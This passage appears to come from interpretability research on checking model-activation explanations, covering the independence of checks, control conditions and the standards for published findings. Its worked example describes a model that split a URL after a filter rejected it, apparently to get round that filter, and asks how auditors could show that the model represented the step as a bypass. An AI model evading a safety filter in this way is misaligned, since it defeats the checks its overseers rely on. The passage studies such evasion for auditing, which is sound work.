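A check that is likely to repeat the original error is not independent. Another explanation from the same verbalizer is a weak check, and so is a judge that reads only the explanations. The reconstructor isn't much better, since Denamganaï found that falsifying one claim in an explanation barely changed the reconstruction error.

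The requirements can be lighter when an error would do less harm. An auditor who only wants a hypothesis needs little more than a way to test it. A comparison needs controls in both conditions, because the false-alarm rate may differ between them. A published finding about what a model knew or intended needs all four items.

For the URL filter, such a report would first state that the model split the address after the filter had rejected it, which the transcript establishes. It would then give the share of explanations at those tokens that mentioned bypassing a filter, and the same share for harmless code that also joins pieces of text. If the two shares were similar, the explanations would add no evidence beyond the transcript. If the first were much higher, they would support the claim that the model represented the step as a way around the filter. To show that this representation influenced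 the model's choice, the auditors would still have to change the activation and see whether the model acted differently.
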